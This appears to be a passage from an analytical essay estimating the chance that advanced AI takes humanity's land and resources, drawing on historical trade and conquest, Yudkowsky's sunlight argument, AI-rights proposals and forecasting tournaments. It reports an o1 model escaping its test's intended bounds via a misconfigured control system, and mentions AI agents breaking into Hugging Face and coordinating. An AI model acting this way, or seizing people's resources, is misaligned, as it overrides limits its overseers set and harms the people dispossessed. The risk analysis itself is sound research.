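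If she has a field that feeds her, she can turn the offer down and live as before. The guarantee depends on her keeping her resources, because it compares trading with what she could do using them on her own. It gives a stronger party no reason to leave her the field. As Yudkowsky points out, trading peacefully with Native Americans would not always have made Europeans richer than taking their land, because the land could be worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners would produce.

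Horses are the usual example of workers whose labour stopped paying for their keep. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), counts 3.25 million working horses in Britain in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. American farms had about 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and about three million in 1960. Clark notes that every horse could have stayed employed at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered its feed. Owners sent some to slaughter and bred fewer to replace those that died. Farmers had used roughly a quarter of America's harvested cropland to grow feed for horses and mules, and they converted most of it to other uses.

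Horses never owned any of that cropland, however. A retired dentist also sells no labour, but she can live for decades on her savings. If AI did all the paid work, people with land and shares might live very well, while people who had only their wages would be much closer to the position of the horses. The fall in horse numbers is therefore a serious warning about wages, but it is little evidence about whether advanced AI would respect property. The United States now has between six and seven million horses, more than twice as many as in 1960, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them.

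### Trading with ants

In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that we would trade with ants if we could talk to them. She is responding to the view that advanced AI would have no more reason to trade with us than we have to trade with ants. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. For that it could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. Ants could also scrub the insides of pipes, repair cracks that people can't reach, or leave our kitchens when asked.

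We can't get most of what we might want from ants by force, because killing them gives us only their dirt and a few crumbs. Grace thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AI systems can already talk to people, so the communication problem wouldn't exist between them and us.

Grace acknowledges that ants can do many things that we can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can. She wonders whether AI would want to trade with ants for longer than with us. But she adds that AI might become very powerful well before it can do everything, and that people might remain useful for some niche tasks in the meantime.

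Grace's argument shows that trade with us could be worth something to an AI system, but not that it would be worth more than our land. A colony of talking ants that cleaned floors for $5 a day could still lose its nest if the nest were on the site of a new hospital. The builders might offer the ants honey to move, or they might give them an hour to leave before the digger arrived. Grace counts even this second kind of bargain, in which the ants leave and we don't kill them, as a gain from trade. It is a gain compared with being killed, but if the ants were there first, it is also resource takeover, because they gave up their home under threat.

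Communication makes threats possible as well as offers. Spanish officials ordered Andean villagers into the silver mines at Potosí for more than two centuries, whereas nobody can order an ant to dig a tunnel. Cortés's interpreters helped him win allies against the Aztecs. Being able to talk to advanced AI would therefore make trade easier, but it would also make it easier for AI to coerce or divide us.

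### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Yudkowsky's essay argues against a different reason for calm, that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would not need Earth. He imagines it surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, it would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, about $170 billion at the time, is $77, and Yudkowsky says Arnault won't send you that just because he is rich.

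You would also struggle to sell him a biscuit for $77, because he would have to want it that much and be unable to get one for less elsewhere. The inequality doesn't depend on the size of the Sun. The sunlight is worth very little to the superintelligence, but taking it might use resources worth even less, and whatever humans could offer in exchange might be worth less still.

The argument assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky thinks training pushes AI systems toward wanting this because companies reward persistence. He argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. He cites a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, used it to launch a new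 copy of the program, and had the copy print the answer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face two years later were even more persistent.

Persistence at a task is different from wanting more without limit, though. Yudkowsky also mentions Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn but does nothing to bring about a second game. The o1 model had nothing more to gain from the test once it had the answer. An AI system would want all the sunlight only if it had at least one goal that more energy could always advance a little further. Yudkowsky expects training to produce such a goal among many others, but the o1 test is not evidence of one.

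Even slight concern for people could make sparing them worthwhile. Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, nearly three million times as much as the $77, because they wanted the cathedral back. Yudkowsky accepts that any fondness for life on Earth would change his conclusion. He notes that human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts in total. Even if farming turned only 1% of sunlight into food, people could live on about a two-thousandth of the light that reaches Earth. A superintelligence willing to use a billionth of its energy on us could let all of Earth's sunlight through using less than half of that amount.

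The disagreement is then about whether advanced AI would care this much. Yudkowsky says developers can't instil this concern with current methods. One reason for hope is that AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of concern for strangers and animals. But an AI system might care about something only loosely related to our welfare, such as keeping a few thousand people in a comfortable reserve.

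Sparing us would also take this small a share of AI's resources only once AI controls the Sun's output. In its first decades it would probably have only Earth to draw on, and the farmland and power stations that people own would be a large share of what it could use. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for us wouldn't leave those alone. Like the gorillas, people whom AI spared could still lose most of their land.

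### Giving AI something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing the law to make peace more advantageous. They expect AI systems with human-level abilities to have goals that people don't want, which would put these systems in strategic competition with people. According to the essay *Beyond Control*, they model the starting position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. People would want to shut the AI down before it could act, and the AI would want to disable them first.

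Promising to pay an AI system for good behaviour would not help much today, because the system can't own the payment or sue if it isn't paid. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and bring some claims in court, as corporations do. They propose this for human safety rather than AI welfare. These rights would allow a long series of small trades, and Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from such trades would far exceed the gains from war.

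Repeated trade can reverse the earlier result. Suppose the land is still worth 10 and taking it costs 3. Taking then yields 7, more than a single trade worth 2. But if trade brings in 2 every year, and each year there is a 10% chance that it ends for some unrelated reason, its expected total is 2/0.1, or 20, so the stronger party does better by trading. If its gain from trade later falls to 0.5 a year, the expected total is only 5, and taking pays again. In this example, people are safe as long as the AI gains more than 0.7 a year from trading with them. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a gain that large.

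Salib and Goldstein compare their proposal to the way economic ties promote peace between countries. Those ties help but have failed before. Britain and Germany were among each other's largest trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

The proposal also needs courts that the AI can't ignore. Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that AI systems might obey the law out of self-interest, since they would need property and contracts to deal with one another, and robbing people could put that system at risk. But they might respect one another's property without respecting ours. American settlers had reliable property law among themselves while they dispossessed Indigenous nations.

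AI systems with property rights could also become very rich without breaking any law. If they could outbid people for farmland, families might sell theirs field by field over several generations until they had little left. Each sale might be voluntary, so this would not be a takeover, but the grandchildren might see little difference between this and having the land taken.

### Treaties and battles

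The American frontier offers a test of the inequality because settlers and Indigenous nations sometimes fought over land and sometimes negotiated. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) presents an economic model of that choice. As *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* (Benson, 2006) explains the model, the two sides can gain from negotiating when fighting would cost them more than reaching a deal would, after allowing for any difference in what the land is worth to each.

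Suppose a valley is worth 10 to either side, and the settlers have a 70% chance of winning a war for it. The war would use up resources worth 3 on the settlers' side and 2 on the nation's. The settlers can expect 7 − 3, or 4, from fighting, and the nation 3 − 2, or 1. Fighting therefore wastes 5 of the 10. If negotiating uses up less than that, some treaty will leave both sides better off than war. The model predicts more wars when fighting takes fewer resources or deals become harder to make.

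The historical record broadly fits this account. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* relays journalist John Tierney's summary of Anderson and McChesney's data. From 1790 to 1840, each decade had far more treaties than battles. Over the next three decades, there were more battles than treaties, and after the Civil War battles multiplied and treaties stopped. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the mostly peaceful period slightly earlier, at about 1830.

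A standing army and the move west could explain the shift. Settlers who wanted land once had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, but the army now fought for them at public expense. Its officers also needed battles to win promotion. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* adds that eastern nations farmed land with clear boundaries, while nations on the plains followed the bison, so it was harder to agree on who could sell what.

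These changes happened at roughly the same time, along with the building of the railways and the destruction of the bison herds, so counts by decade can't show how much each contributed. Congress also ended treaty-making with Indigenous nations in 1871, after the House of Representatives objected to having no say in it, but officials kept negotiating land deals and called them agreements, so the end of the treaties was partly a change of name.

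A more serious problem with using these data to forecast takeover is that a treaty could transfer land as completely as a battle. For example, a count of treaties and battles includes the removal of the Cherokees from the Southeast as one treaty. A small faction signed it in 1835, giving up the nation's land there against the wishes of its elected chief. Three years later, soldiers forced out about 16,000 people, of whom perhaps 4,000 died.

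In the model, a peaceful deal can be a takeover. If the settlers' chance of winning the valley rises to 90% and their cost of fighting falls to 1, they can expect 9 − 1, or 8, from a war, while the nation can expect 1 − 2, or −1. The nation would then do better to give up the whole valley for nothing than to fight. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) tested a theory of this kind on the treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to reduce the prices it paid.

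*The Dark Side of Efficiency*, a 2000 law article by Kades, argues that the United States acquired Native American land through the cheapest mix of force and purchase. War could bring heavy losses even to the stronger side. In the 1670s, one in twelve of Plymouth Colony's men died in a single war, and George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that buying land would cost less than fighting for it. Kades rejects a simple choice between raiding and trading. Officials threatened Native nations while bargaining with them, and encouraged settlement that spread disease and depleted the game those nations hunted.

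*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models this earlier pressure formally. The settlers first choose how much violence to use, the Indigenous nation chooses how strongly to resist, and then the settlers offer a price. If the nation refuses, the two sides go to war. The settlers use violence before making an offer because it lowers the price they have to pay, so even a deal that both sides accept may not involve free consent. Outside support that makes resistance easier reduces the violence and raises the price. To estimate how much Indigenous land loss was takeover, a forecaster therefore has to look at what happened before each deal was signed.

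The gain from trade seems to have mattered as well. Kades suggests that the French had more peaceful relations with Indigenous nations than the British did because French merchants wanted furs, and Indigenous trappers were much better at getting them. British colonists mostly wanted to farm, which required land. He also cites the historian Richard White, who found that nations around the Great Lakes and the first Europeans there learned to accommodate each other while neither could get its way by force. This accommodation collapsed when the Americans became strong enough to dictate terms.

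Rival buyers can also protect a weaker seller. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the federal government could acquire land from Indigenous nations. Kades thinks this rule was essential to expropriating land cheaply, because it stopped settlers from bidding against one another. People selling land or electricity to advanced AI would get better prices if many independent systems competed to buy from them. But if the buyers were copies of one model that coordinated as well as the July agents did, they could agree on a single low offer.

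## How much the choice of class changes the probability

A forecaster can start from the probability for a single class, such as conquests, extinctions, invasions or harmless inventions, or pool the classes by combining their probabilities into one. Freitas-Groff pooled his classes in several ways and got very different answers. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages of about 0.03% to 4%. His estimates of the share of human resources under AI control, with or without people's consent, range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%.

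### Four classes and two suspicious averages

The table gives his figures for the share of resources that AI would control after fifty years. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean averages by ratio, so for 0.1% and 10% it is about 1%, while the arithmetic mean is about 5%.

| Class (Freitas-Groff) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.0% | 0.014% |
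| Governments and companies | 20% | 29% |
| Major technologies | 14% | 9% |
| AI's share of the economy | 30.5% | 56% |

The 30.5% average must be a mistake, because it is lower than 34.3%, which Freitas-Groff gives as the lowest estimate in that class. The seven estimates he actually lists run from 52% to 69%, and their simple average is 58%.

Freitas-Groff seems to have caused the error by halving one of the two means for this class but not the other. Doubling 30.5% gives 61%, which fits the listed estimates well. For species and for governments and companies, he also halves the share he expects them to control eventually, because he puts half the weight on the possibility that AI moves too slowly to take much within fifty years. If all four classes had equal weight, replacing 30.5% with 61% would raise their average from 17.5% to about 25%.

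The upper average of 26%, which is supposed to be the geometric mean across the four classes, is doubtful too. Pooling the four geometric means in the table with equal weights gives only about 5%, and the extra weight Freitas-Groff gives to species would lower the result further. The fifty-year figure should also lie between his corresponding figures for the first ten years and the long run, which are 0.8% and 3.3%. Both ends of the "16–26%" range probably contain errors, and Freitas-Groff himself calls the document rough and asks readers not to treat it as the last word.

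The list also has no colonial class. Western Europeans colonised 83% of non-European countries, and adding that figure with the same weight as each of the other four would raise the average from 17.5% to 31%. This calculation mixes the chance of being colonised with shares of resources, so it only indicates how much one missing class can matter.

### Choices inside a class

The arithmetic means of the four classes differ by a factor of about five, or ten with the correction. Choices within the species class can change the probability far more. A forecaster has to decide what to measure and whether to use the human figure alone or spread it over the other great apes or all the primates, as Freitas-Groff also does. The next table applies those choices to three of his measures, before any halving.

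| Measure | Humans alone | Spread over 8 great apes | Spread over 450 primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land used | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Weight of all animals | 4% | 0.5% | 0.009% |
| Weight of all living things | 0.016% | 0.002% | 0.00004% |

The top left figure is more than a million times the bottom right one. The bottom row uses the weight of living matter, which is a poor measure of control, so nobody worried about losing land would choose it. But even if everyone agreed to measure land, the probability could still be 50% or 0.11%.

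Less extreme choices also change the probability. Freitas-Groff lists nine shares for humans alone, which average 49%, or about 25% after halving. That is about four times his 6% for the species class, and using it would move species from the lowest of the four classes to the second highest. Two of the nine shares assume that people will one day use all the land or the whole surface of the Earth. Without those two, the halved average is about 17%.

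In the geometric column, AI's share of the economy is about 4,000 times the figure for species. That gap also comes from a few tiny entries in the species class, which pull its geometric mean down. In the class of governments and companies, one of the seven entries pulls the mean up: the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some country, which hardly means that countries control 99.9% of what people have. With equal weights, dropping that entry lowers the class's geometric mean from about 60% to 34%, again before halving.

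A similar choice arises with past technologies. Freitas-Groff estimates a 17.8% chance that the next technology transforms the world if he counts only the kinds of invention that might have done so, and about 1.3% if he counts every historic invention.

The choice of class matters more for extinction. The arithmetic mean probability over fifty years is 0.005% for known threats such as asteroids and biological weapons and 6.7% for newly capable species, which is more than a thousand times higher. Freitas-Groff points out that only the class of large animals that died out after humans arrived gives a chance of extinction well above 20%. Someone who thinks human extinction is more likely than not must therefore rely heavily on that class or on arguments not based on past frequencies.

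### Two ways to average

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of resource takeover at 80% based on colonial encounters, 15% based on what humans did to other species, 1% based on invasive species and 4% based on past technologies. These inputs are illustrative. Each is close to some figure in the historical record, but those figures measure different things, so the results below are not estimates of the risk from AI.

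With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 25%. To get the geometric mean of odds, she divides each chance of takeover by the chance of no takeover, which gives odds of 4, 0.176, 0.0101 and 0.0417. Their product is 0.000297, and the fourth root of that is 0.131. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.131/1.131, or 11.6%. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds therefore roughly halves her prior, even if her estimate for each case stays the same.

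| Inputs and weights (illustrative) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights of 25% | 25% | 11.6% |
| Colonial 5%, technology 45% | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| Colonial 45%, technology 5% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| Equal weights, invasive species at 0.01% instead of 1% | 24.8% | 4.0% |

Colonial encounters contribute 20 of the 25 percentage points of the arithmetic mean in the first row, so moving 20 points of weight from them to technology cuts the mean to 9.8%, while moving 20 points the other way raises it to 40%. In the last row, where one low figure becomes much lower, the arithmetic mean barely changes but the geometric mean falls by two-thirds. A single class at zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next lowest figure before calculating it.

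The right method depends on what the weights mean. If a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have either of two diseases, one that kills 80% of patients and another that kills 1%, the patient's chance of dying is the arithmetic mean, 40.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give about 17%, which predicts 170 deaths among 1,000 such patients when about 405 would die.

The geometric mean makes more sense when several people estimate the same probability from different information. Someone who says 0.01% is making a much stronger claim than someone who says 1%, but the choice between them barely changes the arithmetic mean because the two numbers are less than one percentage point apart. Jaime Sevilla, whose work Freitas-Groff cites for his method, recommends the geometric mean of odds for pooling forecasts.

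A forecaster who says that AI might turn out like the conquistadors or like the radio is closer to the doctor's position. The arithmetic mean therefore seems the better way to combine reference classes, and it makes very low priors hard to defend. To get a total below 1%, she would have to give a class that implies an 80% probability less than 1.25% of the weight, so she would have to be almost certain that AI won't resemble colonists in the ways that matter.

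Equal weights aren't neutral. Colonial encounters and the extinction of large animals are both records of what humans did, so giving each a quarter of the weight bases half of the answer on human behaviour. Freitas-Groff reduces the weight of measures that largely repeat one another. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar concern about pooling forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share.

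### What evidence can repair

A bad prior does less damage if good evidence arrives later. Say one forecaster starts with a 1% probability that AI will take over and another starts with 25%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will take over as if it won't. The first moves to about 9% and the second to about 77%. To reach 77%, the first would need evidence that is about 330 times as likely if AI will take over.

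A second, independent observation of the same strength would take them to about 50% and 97%. Both would then be very worried, but the second forecaster's odds would still be 33 times the first's. Shared evidence never changes that ratio, but the ratio matters less once both probabilities are high or low enough to justify the same decision.

Evidence should also change the weights on the classes. Suppose the forecaster with the four illustrative inputs sees ten-to-one evidence of a coming takeover. If she updates each class separately and then averages them with the old weights, she gets 50%. If she averages first and then updates, she gets 77%, which is correct provided the evidence would be equally strong whichever class AI belongs to. The first method leaves out the change in weights that the evidence calls for. Signs of a coming takeover are more likely if AI resembles colonists than if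 it resembles past inventions, so seeing them should raise the weight on colonial encounters from 25% to about 63%.

She can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. If she gave colonial encounters a high weight because AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, she can't then treat the break-in as a further reason to expect takeover. Much of the argument over whether AI is an agent or a tool is about evidence that could go into either the choice of class or the update.

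### What forecasters relied on

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record on short-range questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. After four months of discussion, with rewards for persuading others, neither group had changed the other's forecasts much.

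The two medians differ by a factor of about eight in odds, so one piece of evidence slightly weaker than the ten-to-one example would move a superforecaster from one median to the other. The AI experts disagreed more among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more.

Different reference classes don't obviously explain the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation, such as that AI might take over critical systems by persuading the people who run them, cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. None of these reasons is based on how often something has happened. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander contrasts AI with pandemics, for which forecasters have centuries of records.

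As Alexander notes, surviving until 2100 would barely favour one forecast over the other. The chance of survival is 99.6% on the superforecasters' median and 97% on the experts', a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03 to one.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a smaller study that the Forecasting Research Institute then ran to find out why people disagreed. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) read, argued and held video calls. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree.

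The sceptics and the worried group used different reference classes. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the arrival of more intelligent species, which had often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. One worried participant lowered a forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared. But three of the six who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously.

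The groups disagreed about more than reference classes. The worried group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Both groups expected powerful AI, and the median forecast in each was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

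The method of pooling matters even more for these forecasts than it did for the invented classes. The final medians were 20% and 0.12%. Their arithmetic mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to one, and the participants didn't expect evidence nearly that strong soon. The best question they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would discover, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap.

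Their definition of existential catastrophe covers extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. It leaves out a takeover in which billions of people survive with little property or power. Another question came closer by asking when AI would have as much power over people as people had over other animals in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. So the typical sceptic also expected AI to gain that much power, but 405 years later. People might welcome or consent to such a change, so these answers aren't forecasts of AI taking humanity's resources.

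The groups were closer still over a thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30% for a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Much of their dispute was therefore about speed. A sceptic could accept the worried group's comparison with other species and still expect a low risk this century, because humans took tens of thousands of years to displace the mammoths.

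Unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't seem to fully explain the sceptics' views. In the institute's study, they spent a median of 80 hours on the project, could summarise the other side's case well, and still hardly changed their estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts, only 21% of whom had heard of instrumental convergence, and found that the least worried were the least familiar with such concepts. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come first.

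The early results also don't show whether to trust superforecasters or specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts from 2022 with what had happened by mid-2025. On 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. The typical superforecaster had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the typical specialist in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. This is some evidence against starting from the assumption that the world changes slowly. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, because a system can be very good at mathematics without trying to take humanity's resources.

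### Wars, famines and epidemics

Data on past disasters can turn the sceptics' belief in slow change into a rate. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, compiled 85 historical disasters from lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and compared the deaths with the world's population at the time. He found 11 since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which puts the rate of such disasters at about 2% a year. He estimates a rate of about 0.2% a year for disasters that killed at least 10%.

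If those rates hold, the chance of at least one disaster in the next fifty years is about 64% for the smaller kind and 10% for the larger. So the world changes slowly in most years, but a person who lives to 80 should expect at least one event that kills 1% of humanity. Steinhardt's records are probably less complete for earlier centuries, and he notes that such disasters have been far rarer since about 1950.

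This class has a proper denominator because it counts every year since 1500, including years without a disaster. But it measures deaths from all causes. A famine is not a lasting seizure of land, and most of the disasters didn't involve a party much more capable than its victims. The rate is best read as a background risk that people would face even without AI, so a forecaster who pooled it with colonial encounters would be averaging estimates of different risks.

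Steinhardt finds that a disaster's probability is roughly inversely proportional to the share of humanity it kills, so one that kills ten times as large a share is about a tenth as likely. This rule must fail somewhere between the disasters on record and extinction. Extended to extinction, it would give a probability of 0.02% a year, or about 1% over fifty years. That means one extinction every 5,000 years on average, but our species has lasted for at least 200,000 years. The rate is too high even allowing for the fact that only a surviving species can estimate it.

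Steinhardt forecasts the chance that a disaster kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. No past technology caused a disaster that large by itself, which he counts as a reason to expect less harm from AI. But many of the worst killers in history could copy themselves, as germs do, or coordinate in large numbers, as armies do, and AI may be able to do both. He starts with a background chance of 5%, based on the historical rate, and adds 10 percentage points for AI, so two-thirds of his total comes from his judgement about AI.
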